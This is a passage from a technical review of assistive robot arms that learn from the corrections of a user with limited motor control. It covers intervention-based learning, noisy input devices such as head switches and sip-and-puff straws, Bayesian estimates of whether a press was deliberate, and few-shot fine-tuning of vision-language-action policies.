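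Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with people supervising a simulated car. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Road | Result | EIL | *HG-DAgger* | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance, in simulator units | 130 | 510 | 928 |
| | Ended early | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| | Ended early | 30% | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Completed | 48% | 52% | 51% |
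| | Ended early | 44% | 45% | 40% |

The experiments also included a simulated humanoid, with a computed expert in place of a person because people can't control the humanoid well enough. LfDI scored 3,863 and the closest alternative 3,739, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. Delay had a clearer effect in a separate test on the humanoid, where *HG-DAgger*, with equal amounts of data, scored 4,165 when the expert stepped in early and 3,343 when it stepped in late.

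None of these tests involved an assistive arm, and the gains may not carry over to Ruth's. The highway result took more than 2,200 interventions, which would take Ruth about a year if she corrected six of her 60 daily approaches. The labels also matter. Replacing people's own delay labels with preset ones raised the share of highway runs that ended early from 34% to 58%. The experts also took the wheel after stepping in, which provided actions to train on, while Ruth's switch gives only a time. Without the training on altered expert actions, 99% of runs ended early.

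The timing of corrections may still be more useful than that last number suggests. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a real Kinova arm. One version of their method learned from how people corrected the arm, by ranking the corrected movement above the one it replaced. Another learned from when people corrected it, by assuming that they thought the robot's behavior was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. The first version worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The second was nearly as good at this and better at predicting how soon people would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Combining the two worked well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

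That is encouraging for someone with a single switch, but the system had access to the true goals during training, and a robot in Ruth's home would not. Wang and Fitzgerald also left out corrections from the last tenth of each movement, and these late corrections cause most of the trouble. Nobody has yet used the learned values to change what a robot does.

### When nobody intervenes

Corrections are rare, so it is tempting to learn from the rest of the meal as well. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, state the assumption openly: if the person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions were good enough. In outline, their model is

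P(intervene) = F(Q_person − Q_robot − c)

Q_person is the value of what the person would do, Q_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. F turns the difference into a probability. When c is high, people tolerate larger errors, so if they don't intervene, it means only that the robot wasn't much worse than they would have been. The method did at least as well as the alternatives on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people followed the same model that the method uses to interpret their behavior.

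Other methods differ in how much they infer from a person not intervening. EIL does this most directly, by labeling uncorrected behavior as good. Sirius trains on both the robot's own actions and people's takeovers, and uses the history of interventions to set how much weight each part gets. LfDI treats the lack of an intervention as a sign that the robot's errors stayed below the person's threshold, and *RLIF* (2023), a reinforcement learning method, penalizes only what leads to an intervention. *HG-DAgger* avoids this inference by training only on what people do when they take over.

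Under the noisily rational model, a robot can quickly draw the wrong conclusion from silence. Suppose it starts with even odds that Ruth likes an approach from the right. The approach is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, stopping is worth 0, and β = 1. Each time she doesn't press, the odds that she likes it are multiplied by e, about 2.7, so after five silent bites they are 148 to 1.

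But if Ruth is talking to her husband and would think of pressing on only one bite in ten, the same five silent bites should raise the probability only from 50% to 56%. A robot that doesn't account for her distraction will become almost certain on hardly any evidence. Bıyık counts silence as approval only if the person is present and able to intervene. A robot in a home would have to check this at every bite. The condition would also fail if Ruth's movement made her press too late or kept her from pressing at all.

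### People correct good and bad robots differently

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to place colored shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts. Half of the participants supervised a competent robot, which was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts, and the other half supervised one that was on course to succeed in only 25%. The researchers also varied legibility, meaning how early an observer can guess where the arm is going.

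People corrected the competent robot sooner and over smaller deviations than the other robot when the movements were legible or simply direct. With legible movements, they corrected the competent robot with 16% of the path remaining, compared with 4% for the other. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or corrected a success.

The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of its successes. For the competent robot, it reports 2.8% and 9.8%. The missed-failure rates are inconsistent with the paper's figures for the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 attempts. Missing 11.3% of those would leave about 5 failures and about 16 successes uncorrected, so about 26% of uncorrected attempts would be failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. The same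 calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%, but the paper gives 7.1%.

The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the labels of these two rates. If so, people missed 4.1% of the weak robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent one's, which reverses the paper's conclusion. Either way, silence was a less reliable sign of success with the weak robot, so the data don't support Wang and colleagues' advice to trust silence less when a robot is highly competent.

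The finding that people step in sooner with a competent robot doesn't depend on those labels, and it makes updates harder to judge by counting corrections. If Ruth corrects her robot arm more often after an update, the arm may have become worse, or it may have improved enough that she expects more of it.

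## How far to trust corrections from a user with limited motor control

The learning methods described so far assume that a person meant to make each correction and made it soon after noticing a problem. Both assumptions can fail when Ruth uses her head switch. A spasm can throw her head against it while the spoon is moving exactly as she wants. When she does object, she may press the switch a second late or miss it.

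Ruth's corrections deserve as much weight as other people's, because only the signal that conveys them is unreliable. A robot can reasonably estimate whether she meant to press, but it should not judge whether she is right to want the spoon on her left, because that is her decision.

### From intention to recorded signal

To correct a robot, a person has to notice a problem, decide what the robot should do instead, remember which input to use, and make the movement. A device then turns the movement into a signal. Errors can occur at each step, and they depend largely on the device.

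| Device | What the robot receives | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Direction and size of a push | Tremor, spasms, directions the hand can barely reach |
| Single switch | The time of a press | Late, missed and accidental presses |
| Head array (switches around the headrest) | Which switch the head touched | Stiff neck, spasms, tiredness from repeated presses |
| Sip-and-puff (a straw that senses breath pressure) | A hard or soft sip or puff | Poor breath control, tiredness, saliva in the straw |
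| Gaze tracker | Where the person is looking | Glances that aren't choices, and the wait needed to rule them out |
| Speech | Words | Unclear speech, kitchen noise, a mouth full of food |

A robot arm needs six numbers to place a spoon, three for the spoon's position and three for its angle. A three-axis joystick supplies three at a time and a sip-and-puff straw supplies one, so the user has to keep switching between modes that each control part of the movement. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024), two people with spinal cord injuries used a straw to move a cup from a shelf to a table. One of them switched modes 135 times in a single unassisted attempt, about once every 3.4 seconds. A policy trained on that recording as a demonstration would learn to pause and to move along one axis at a time, even though the user moved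 that way only because of the straw.

Switching modes also takes time. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes a common system that scrolls through the modes on a screen until the user breathes out to choose one. It compared this system with a faster alternative, but only on eight healthy people. If six modes each stay on screen for a second, the user waits about three seconds on average, so the spoon arrives before the user can switch modes.

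Speech avoids the modes but adds a delay. The system in *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control*, also tested on healthy people, processed a command in 75 milliseconds, but first waited for half a second of quiet. A spoon moving at 10 centimeters a second would travel nearly 6 centimeters after Ruth finished saying "stop". If her husband kept talking, the software might never detect that quiet. Speech can also be less accurate. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, two volunteers, at least one of them with tetraplegia, scored 93.3% and 86.6% on a set of wheelchair skills using head control, but 63.3% and 66.6% using their voices.

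Fatigue can make a correction look smaller than the person intended. Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, asked ten people with motor impairments to steer a household robot through a web page. None chose the mode that moved the robot a little with each click, because repeated clicking tired them. One, who used a head array, couldn't press and hold. The robot in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treated a physical correction as finished when the person stopped pushing, then headed for the nearest possible goal, so someone who tired halfway could send it to a goal they didn't want.

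*Evaluation of head orientation and neck muscle EMG signals* found that a joystick was only slightly faster and more accurate than head movements or muscle signals for controlling an arm in three dimensions, so the input device isn't always the main problem. Performance stayed steady over the two blocks of trials analyzed, but that doesn't show how well someone would perform at the end of a long day.

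### Working back from the signal

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, built a model that separates the input a person meant to give from the input the device recorded. Write *a* for what the person wants the robot to do, *i* for the input they intend, and *m* for the input the device records. Then

P(a | m) = η · P(a) · Σᵢ P(m | i) · P(i | a)

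where the sum runs over every input the person could have intended, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

P(a) is how likely the person is to want each action in the current situation. P(i | a) describes how well they remember which input produces each action. Gopinath and colleagues note that this memory can fail under time pressure or mental fatigue. P(m | i) describes how the body and the device distort the input, for example when a soft puff registers as a hard one. The system estimates P(i | a) and P(m | i) for each user in short tests. It shows an action and asks for the matching input, then names an input and records what the person produces.

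Suppose a soft puff into a straw moves the arm forward and a hard puff switches modes. The arm is halfway to a cup, so there is a 90% chance the user wants to keep moving and a 10% chance they want to switch. They remember the controls correctly 95% of the time. The straw registers 20% of their soft puffs and 90% of their hard puffs as hard. It now registers a hard puff.

- If they wanted to move, the chance of a hard puff was 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235.
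- If they wanted to switch, it was 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865.

Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives a 71% chance that the user wanted to keep moving, so they probably didn't mean to give the recorded command to switch modes.

The system steps in only when its best guess at the intended input differs from the recorded one and its uncertainty is below a set limit. It can then block the input or replace it with that guess. Gopinath and colleagues compared blocking, replacing and no assistance in 360 trials, in which ten people used a straw to steer a simulated robot along set paths. They don't report that any of the ten had a motor impairment. Replacing inputs gave the shortest times, more completed trials and a lower reported workload. Blocking them gave the longest times, probably because people had to stop and work out the right input. Participants still felt blocking made them more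 efficient.

P(a) is the dangerous term for a robot that learns from corrections. The program in this experiment was given the path, so it could work out which command would be useful next, but a feeding robot has no such information about what Ruth wants. If it takes P(a) from its own policy, which favors the right side, it will treat her request for the left as a probable slip. The further the policy is from her actual preferences, the more of her corrections the robot will discard. P(a) should instead come from choices she has confirmed, or give every option the same probability.

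The assistance in the 2024 follow-up with the cup didn't require information about the task. It intervened only when a command would cause a collision, and used the time since the last command to estimate what the user had meant. The two participants had 13 collisions in four unassisted attempts and none in four assisted ones. The participant who had switched modes so often finished about 30% faster with assistance, but succeeded in only one of two attempts both with and without it. Both participants found the robot obstructive. The calibration tests confused one of them, which made the model of her inputs less accurate. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues concluded that calibration should resemble real use of the arm.

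That system would replace a dangerous command if its uncertainty was at most 0.9, on a scale where 1 means all the options are equally likely. In the example with two options, a 71% guess has an uncertainty of 0.87, so it would pass despite a 29% chance of being wrong. That threshold may be reasonable for avoiding a collision, but it is a poor standard for deciding what to store as Ruth's preference.

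### Differences between users

Most people who test robots are not disabled, and it's unclear how much that matters. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people. Each controlled a robot arm with a joystick, a head array and a straw to do two household tasks, such as scooping cereal or stacking a cup. One injured participant couldn't use the joystick and another, who wore a neck brace, couldn't use the head array.

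How people gave commands depended mainly on the device. Injury made no clear difference to how smooth their inputs were or how often they switched modes, though it did affect how frequently they gave commands with the joystick. However, the number of mode switches was less closely related to how hard people found the task in the injured group (a correlation of 0.26) than in the uninjured group (0.49). This corresponds to about 7% of the variation in difficulty in the injured group and 24% in the uninjured group. Heart rate variability didn't track difficulty in either group.

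Data from uninjured people may therefore help a robot learn the quirks of a straw or a joystick, but it is a poor guide to when Ruth is struggling. Injury may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because their average ages were 45 and 27 and only one of the eight injured participants was a woman.

Two people with the same diagnosis may also differ in which directions they can reach. Some methods, such as the one by Losey and colleagues, learn more from a harder push. With such a method, a person who can move a joystick only 40% of the way to the left would seem to care less about moving the robot left.

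Thompson, Loke and Argall (2022), in *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation*, corrected for this by stretching each person's reachable range to fill the joystick's full range. Participants first pushed and twisted the joystick to reach targets on a screen. The program drew a boundary around the positions they reached, leaving out those where the joystick changed direction more than eight times a second, which suggested tremor or a spasm. A second version also smoothed the signal whenever it became shaky.

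Of eight people recruited, one couldn't do the task because of severely reduced arm mobility and another because of fatigue. Of the remaining six, three were stroke survivors and three had spinal cord injuries. The table shows how many of 119 targets each reached.

| Participant | Original joystick | Remapped | Remapped and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 119 | 119 |
| 2 | 118 | 119 | 117 |
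| 3 | 118 | 118 | 117 |
| 4 | 109 | 107 | 109 |
| 5 | 118 | 112 | 112 |
| 6 | 105 | 109 | 116 |

Participant 6, who had the most trouble at the start, gained the most. Participant 5 did worse, perhaps because the filter had discarded positions they could reach on purpose. Remapping alone also helped five of the six participants reach targets sooner, but smoothing didn't, possibly because averaging the signal adds a delay. A robot could apply the same kind of map to a recorded correction before learning from it, but the results varied so much that someone should first check that the map helps that user.

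### Telling a spasm from a deliberate push

A robot with a force sensor can measure how the force of a push changes over time, as well as how strong it is. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) built a robot that places food inside the mouths of people who can't lean forward. It has a force sensor on the utensil and two cameras on its wrist. When something touches the utensil, a classifier uses the next 100 milliseconds of force and face movement to label the contact as an accidental bump, a spasm, a bite, or the tongue guiding the food.

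The arm gives way to both a spasm and a tongue push, but the robot still needs to tell them apart because some people can only bite on one side and use their tongue to show a carer where the food should go. In a test with 14 people imitating such a user, a version of the robot that treated the two alike felt comfortable, but only the version that distinguished them could store the preferred side.

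In that test the researchers told the robot which kind of contact was happening, so its success didn't depend on the classifier. They measured the classifier separately using F1, a score that is lowered by both missed and false detections and is 1 when there are none. It scored 0.872 on a person whose data it hadn't trained on, but only 0.719 on contacts from the less controlled test with the 14 people. Training on about ten examples of each contact type from each person raised the lower score to 0.772.

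All of these scores come from people without mobility limitations who imitated spasms. The complete robot also fed 13 people who need help with eating, three of whom have unexpected spasms, and they rated it safe and comfortable. That is good evidence for how the arm responds to contact, but it doesn't show how often the classifier would mistake a real spasm for a preference.

A weak push raises a different problem, because the person may have changed their mind or may just be tired. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, addressed this in a robot worn on the arm. It measures muscle activity and estimates the forces between the arm and the robot. A steady push against the robot's path counts as evidence *E*₁ that the person wants a different movement. A mismatch between muscle activity and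 the force it produces counts as evidence *E*₂ that the available strength has changed. The share of the adjustment that goes to the movement then heads toward

α = (E₁ + 0.5·E₀) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₀)

where E₀ is a small constant that keeps α near one half when there is little evidence. With E₁ = 0.6, E₂ = 0.2 and E₀ = 0.2, α is 0.7, so the robot mostly changes its path and adjusts its estimate of the person's strength less.

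Nine healthy people tested the robot by reaching to different heights with different loads. Separating the two causes cut the average error in following the intended movement from 0.041 to 0.017 radians (about 2.3 to 1 degrees). After the participants did a tiring exercise, the robot lowered its estimates of their strength and gave more help. Ruth has too little arm movement to use this robot, but the same idea could apply to neck muscles and a head switch.

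### What one press is worth

A switch gives the robot no force to examine, so the robot has to rely on how often Ruth presses when she means to and when she doesn't. Say that she objects to one motion in ten. She flags 80% of the motions she objects to, and accidentally flags 10% of the others. "Bad" here means only that Ruth doesn't want the motion. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged motion was bad:

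(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

Over 60 approaches a day by the feeding arm, the user would make about 4.8 deliberate flags and 5.4 accidental ones, so a single flag has about a 47% chance of being deliberate. If the arm repeats the motion at the next bite and she flags it again, the chance that she is deliberately objecting to it rises to 88%.

| Ruth's response | If she flags 80% of bad motions | If she flags 30% |
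|---|---|---|
| One flag | 47% | 25% |
| Two independent flags | 88% | 50% |
| No flag | 2% | 8% |

The last row shows why silence from some users is weak evidence. If Ruth can flag only 30% of the motions she dislikes, not flagging a motion lowers the chance that it was bad from 10% to just 8%. Wang and colleagues point out that current methods for learning from people's labels need nearly all the labels to be right.

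The 88% also depends on the two flags being independent. If a spasm or an awkward sitting position caused the first, it may well cause the second. If there is a 50% chance that one accidental press is followed by another, two flags mean only a 59% chance that the motion was bad.

The robot should still respond to every press while the spoon is moving, because an unnecessary stop delays Ruth by a few seconds and a missed one could hurt her. It can then wait for better evidence before it changes its policy.

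### Getting better evidence

Calibration would replace the invented rates with Ruth's own. A carer could ask her to press the switch at certain points during practice meals and count how often she succeeds. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Accidental presses are easier to count, because the robot can log them while the arm is parked and the switch does nothing. The tests need to cover evenings as well as mornings. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes body signals as varying widely within one person as well as between people.

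The robot could also ask Ruth to confirm what she meant. At the rates in the example, it would ask about ten questions a day if it asked after every flag. Her answers would help most if they came through a different channel, such as a spoken "yes", because a spasm that pressed the switch once could press it again. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) proposes having the robot change the situation so that the person's next command is less ambiguous. For instance, a feeding arm could pause where the left and right approaches separate, so that a press there would more clearly be about which side to approach from.

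After dinner, Ruth could watch short recordings of the flagged bites with her husband and explain what was wrong, without having to react quickly. Ten 20-second clips would take less than four minutes. Including a few randomly chosen unflagged bites would show how many problems she had been unable to flag. But a recording doesn't show how hard the fork pressed on her lip, and she may not remember, so this works better for judging the side and speed of the fork's approach than for judging comfort.

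Using brain signals could in principle let a user correct the robot without moving. When people notice an error, an electrode cap can often pick up a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within about a third of a second. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020) tested this with eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight uninjured people. Participants steered a robot arm by moving one hand. In 30% of trials, the system took control and lifted the robot's hand by 5 centimeters. The researchers had trained the classifier that detected the responses on other, uninjured people, and adjusted only its threshold for each participant.

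| Classifier | Group | Errors detected | Correct trials without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, used live | Spinal cord injury | 46.9% | 71.9% |
| | Uninjured | 56.4% | 77.9% |
| Personal, tested afterward | Spinal cord injury | 55.0% | 77.9% |
| | Uninjured | 71.5% | 86.1% |

Four of the eight injured participants showed no clear error signal, and the general classifier did no better than chance for them. If the injured group's live results held for Ruth's meals, a detected signal would raise the estimated chance that a motion was bad from 10% to only about 16% with the general classifier, or about 22% with the personal one. Even these figures may be too high. The correct trials lasted only about two seconds, and a longer approach leaves more time for false alarms. The error in the study, a robot suddenly stopping and lifting its hand, is also more obvious than a spoon on the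 wrong side. The study required working arms and excluded people with major spasms, so it provides little evidence about someone like Ruth.

Carers can usually give faster and more precise corrections than any of these methods, but those corrections may reflect the carer's preferences rather than the user's. Ranganeni and colleagues also tested their robot with 13 people without motor impairments who could serve as carers. Some of them chose to move the robot in small steps because they were afraid of damaging it, while the disabled participants avoided that mode. A carer in a hurry might speed up the spoon, and the robot would record that the user prefers fast bites.

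The robot should therefore store who made each correction. A carer can reliably report that the scoop came up empty or that food fell off the fork. But when a carer moves the spoon to the left, the robot should treat that as Ruth's preference only if she asked for it or confirms it later. The carer must still be able to stop the arm at any time, but the robot shouldn't treat a safety stop as evidence of what Ruth likes.

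## Fine-tuning the policy on a few examples from the home

The arm scoops Ruth's yogurt well, but the same movement brings her only half a spoonful of mashed potato. No setting can fix this kind of problem, so the policy needs retraining.

An installer or carer first records a few successful scoops with different foods and bowls. The manufacturer decides which of the policy's weights may change, and a computer trains those weights on the new examples. The old version keeps running until the new one passes its tests, so Ruth can still use the arm to eat.

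### What training changes

Boix-Granell, San-Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a standard imitation loss, which measures how badly the policy matches the examples:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ)

θ stands for the weights and N for the number of demonstrations. aᵢₜ is the action at step t of demonstration i, and oᵢₜ is what the robot had sensed by then. π_θ is the probability that the policy gives to that action, so the loss falls as the demonstrated actions become more likely. Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 use the squared error described earlier, computed on the examples from the home.

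In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, which together form an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a fixed scale. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so training changes only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the policy behaves exactly as before until training begins. Removing the adapter restores the original policy.

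Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *FlowCorrect* that fixing a movement in one part of the workspace can change movements elsewhere, because the same small adapter acts on all of them. For example, an adapter trained on scooping could alter how the fork reaches Ruth's mouth.

### Which weights to change

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the base policy. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six VLAs on simulated tasks. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six reached 97–99% success with all 432 demonstrations, but with 50 demonstrations, about five per task, their success rates ranged from 31% to 94%. π0.5 did better with 25 demonstrations (75.0%) than its predecessor π0 did with 50 (63.0%). But newer models weren't always easier to adapt. With 25 demonstrations, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 reached 44.8%, while its successor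 N1.6 reached only 4.5%.

These numbers are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each saved version of a policy 400 times and reported the best version's result, and that much testing isn't possible at Ruth's table.

They also tried training only the part of each model that produces actions, leaving the part that handles images and language fixed. On a set of longer tasks, π0.5 fell from 98% to 47%, while the three newest GR00T models changed by at most 6 percentage points. This is probably because Nvidia had largely kept the image and language part of GR00T fixed during the original training, while Physical Intelligence had trained both parts of π0.5 together, although the models differ in other ways too. The maker should specify which weights may change, because an installer can't tell by looking at the arm.

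The best choice also depends on what is different about the home. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (September 2026), Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues fine-tuned each part of five VLAs on its own and measured how far its weights moved. Adapting to new lighting and colors mostly changed the vision encoder, which processes images. Adapting to reworded instructions changed the language part, and adapting to new objects changed both the vision encoder and the part that produces actions.

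The method estimates these needs in about 90 seconds from ten observations in the new setting, without demonstrations. It then gives larger adapters to the parts that need more change and none to parts that need very little. Training used 20 demonstrations and took about 20 minutes on one data-center GPU. The table shows successes out of 30 attempts with a real arm. For the "new scene" columns, the team changed the scene again without retraining.

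| What changed | Adapter weights | Chosen layers | All weights | Chosen layers, new scene | All weights, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting or background | 37 million | 27 | 25 | 23 | 9 |
| Object | 60 million | 26 | 24 | 21 | 8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 3.1 million | 21 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Part of the object to grasp | 60 million | 13 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Target partly hidden | 32 million | 16 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
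| Several at once | 100 million | 25 | 24 | 20 | 9 |

With reworded instructions, training 3.1 million weights worked almost as well as training all 7.5 billion. The placement of those weights made the difference, since adapters of about the same size spread evenly through the model succeeded only 7 times, barely more than the unadapted policy's 5. A well-placed adapter of this size might therefore be enough to adapt an arm's policy to the short phrases Ruth uses. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about 6 megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for a full copy of the policy.

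The "part of the object" test, in which the robot had to grasp a teapot by its spout instead of its handle, is the closest to a personal preference. It also had the worst results, with 13 successes at best. Full fine-tuning might have done better in the "new scene" columns with fewer than the ten passes over the examples that every method used. The chosen layers beat the best competing adapters by margins too small to be statistically reliable.

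### One mug in one light

Suppose the carer records 12 lifts of Ruth's white mug before breakfast, on a black tray with the blinds down. At ten seconds per lift and 20 steps a second, that gives 2,400 pairs of observations and actions, most of them nearly identical. A policy with billions of weights can match them in many ways. It could find the mug by its shape or reach for the brightest patch on the tray, with the same loss. If it learns to reach for the brightest patch, the arm lifts the mug every morning but misses when the afternoon sun falls across the tray or the carer puts out a blue mug. This is overfitting, where the policy learns details of the examples that don't hold elsewhere.

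*ExpReS-VLA* (Syed, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, shows how severe this can be. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model, on 12 demonstrations and tested it on a real arm. They then changed one thing about each task, such as the cloth under the mug or the type of soda can.

| Task | Conditions | Ordinary fine-tuning | ExpReS-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
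| Put the mug in a bowl | Familiar | 21 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| | New cloth | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Move the 7UP can | Familiar | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| | Diet 7UP | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All five tasks | Familiar | 127 of 150 (84.7%) | 147 of 150 (98%) |
| | Changed | 16 of 50 (32%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |

A model with the same design but no pretraining succeeded in 24 of the 50 attempts under changed conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore erased whatever advantage pretraining gave there.

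ExpReS-VLA stores compressed records of past successes and failures, finds those most similar to the current example, and mixes some of them into each training step. This is a form of experience replay, which the next section covers. An extra term in the loss pushes the policy's representation of a situation closer to those of past successes and further from those of past failures. Without that term, the policy succeeded in 48 attempts under changed conditions instead of 49, so the records of failures may have added very little.

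The paper's abstract says that adapting the model takes 31 seconds on one high-end consumer graphics card, but the results section says that collecting the 12 demonstrations took 31 seconds. The 31 seconds is more likely the training time, because it would leave under three seconds for each demonstration.

The method has two limits that matter at mealtimes. A person has to label each real attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy plans a whole movement from the first image, which assumes that the camera, lighting and layout won't change. That can work for a mug on a table, but it's unsuitable for moving a spoon toward a person, whose head may move.

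The simplest way to protect against overfitting is to vary the examples by using several mugs, recording in morning and evening light, and putting the tray in different places. More variety requires more examples. In simulated tests with four objects on one surface, Ye and colleagues got 25% success from 8 demonstrations per object and 75% from 16. With four surfaces, they needed 24 demonstrations for each pairing of object and surface to reach 75%.

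If only the camera has moved, one demonstration may be enough. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, fine-tuned π0.5 on a single demonstration from a new camera position. The policy could then do the task they had shown it but generally failed at others, because most of the change in the weights concerned that task. To isolate the part that concerned the camera, they fine-tuned the base policy a second time, on a demonstration of the same task from the old camera position, and subtracted:

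δ = (θ_new view − θ_base) − (θ_old view − θ_base)

The change due to the task appears in both brackets and largely cancels. Filtering some noise out of what remains and adding the result to the base policy should adapt all its tasks to the new view. The method outperformed other ways of adapting from one demonstration, in simulation and on real robots. If the carer knocked the camera mount, one recorded demonstration of lifting the cup might also correct the scoop and fork tasks.

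### Examples that ask little of Ruth

Ruth can't drive the arm through 20 careful scoops, so most of the examples have to come from elsewhere.

| Source | What others do | What Ruth does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer or remote operator | Drive the arm through each task 10 to 50 times | Nothing for scooping; sits through the bites for feeding | Her preferences, unless she states them first |
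| Human video | Film the task once | Nothing, or takes one bite | How hard to press |
| Corrective nudges | Adjust the arm during about ten failed attempts | Points out the failure | Objects with a different shape |
| Practice in a scan of the home | Scan the room and photograph the objects | Nothing | Her body and how food behaves |

An operator's demonstrations are the most direct source of examples because they contain the exact movements of this arm in this kitchen, but they are slow to make. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that collecting 50 demonstrations of one task by remote control and training adapters on them took 4.0 to 4.9 hours. For feeding, 20 examples would mean a whole meal with a stranger controlling the fork. The operator's habits also end up in the data, so Ruth needs to say which side she wants before the recording starts.

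HOST replaces all this with one video of a person doing the task. The policy estimates how much of the filmed task the robot has completed, predicts what the robot's own cameras should show next, and works out the actions that would produce those images. It learned to do this in advance from 193,462 recorded robot movements and 5,847 human videos. Its weights stay frozen in the home, so deleting the video removes the skill.

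HOST succeeded 62% of the time on tasks that needed new skills, and took an average of 29 seconds to acquire each skill. The best of three models fine-tuned with adapters on 50 demonstrations succeeded 56% of the time. After fine-tuning, the three models kept only 20% to 43% of their original success on seven tasks they had previously learned.

*One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit with a different method. Its video-guided version of π0.5 succeeded in 72.5% of attempts at four new tasks on a real robot, compared with 45% without the video. With the video, the robot folded pants in 7 of 10 attempts, which it never managed without it. It sorted workpieces correctly in only 2 of 10 attempts, even with the video.

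Ruth's husband could film himself scooping potato in half a minute. A video of him feeding her would be less useful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, video doesn't show contact forces. The robot could copy the path of the spoon without learning how lightly he rests it on her lip.

Nudges suit a movement that is nearly right. In *FlowCorrect*, a person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and shifts the arm slightly while the policy keeps running. An adapter of about 10,000 weights learns to steer the policy toward the corrected movement:

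v_new = v_base + g · v_adapter

Here v is the direction in which a flow-matching policy moves from noise toward an action. The gate g is a small network that outputs 1 in situations like the corrected ones and 0 in all others, so the base policy should still control the robot there.

Welte and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks, including pouring and setting a cup upright. For each situation in which the base policy did badly, they collected ten corrected attempts. They also added five successful attempts that needed no correction. In those situations, success rose from 4 of 160 attempts to 134. Retraining the whole policy on the same data raised it to 147. But over 30 ordinary positions per task, the nudged version succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the retrained policy and 49.8% for the base policy. Without the gate, the nudged version dropped to 54.2%. Without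 the five successful attempts, the retrained policy dropped to 36.7%, well below the base policy. The corrections recorded for Ruth's arm should therefore be saved along with some successful bites.

The nudges failed in two cases. With a smaller cup, the pouring correction failed in 8 of 10 attempts. When two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions, the adapter tended to apply the wrong one. Ruth can't hold the controller, but she could flag the bad scoops with her switch and leave the nudging to her carer.

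Demonstrations can also be generated in simulation, without anyone moving the robot. For *Splat2Act*, Ye and colleagues scan a room with a phone for 20 to 30 minutes, then take one photo of each object and enter its dimensions. Software builds a realistic 3D copy of the room and finds the surfaces where objects could stand. A scripted program then uses the exact position of everything in the simulation to pick up objects, and saves the successful attempts. It produces about 60 successes an hour on one GPU, so 500 demonstrations take roughly eight hours.

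Training on these demonstrations has two stages. The first, broad stage uses 1,024 demonstrations with hundreds of objects from a public library, either in the user's room or across 101 scanned scenes. It trains the policy on the robot, on picking things up and on many surfaces. The second, personal stage uses about 500 demonstrations with the user's own objects (here a pill bottle, a can of Spam and a can of tomato soup) on the surfaces in the user's room. The table shows success in simulation after the personal stage.

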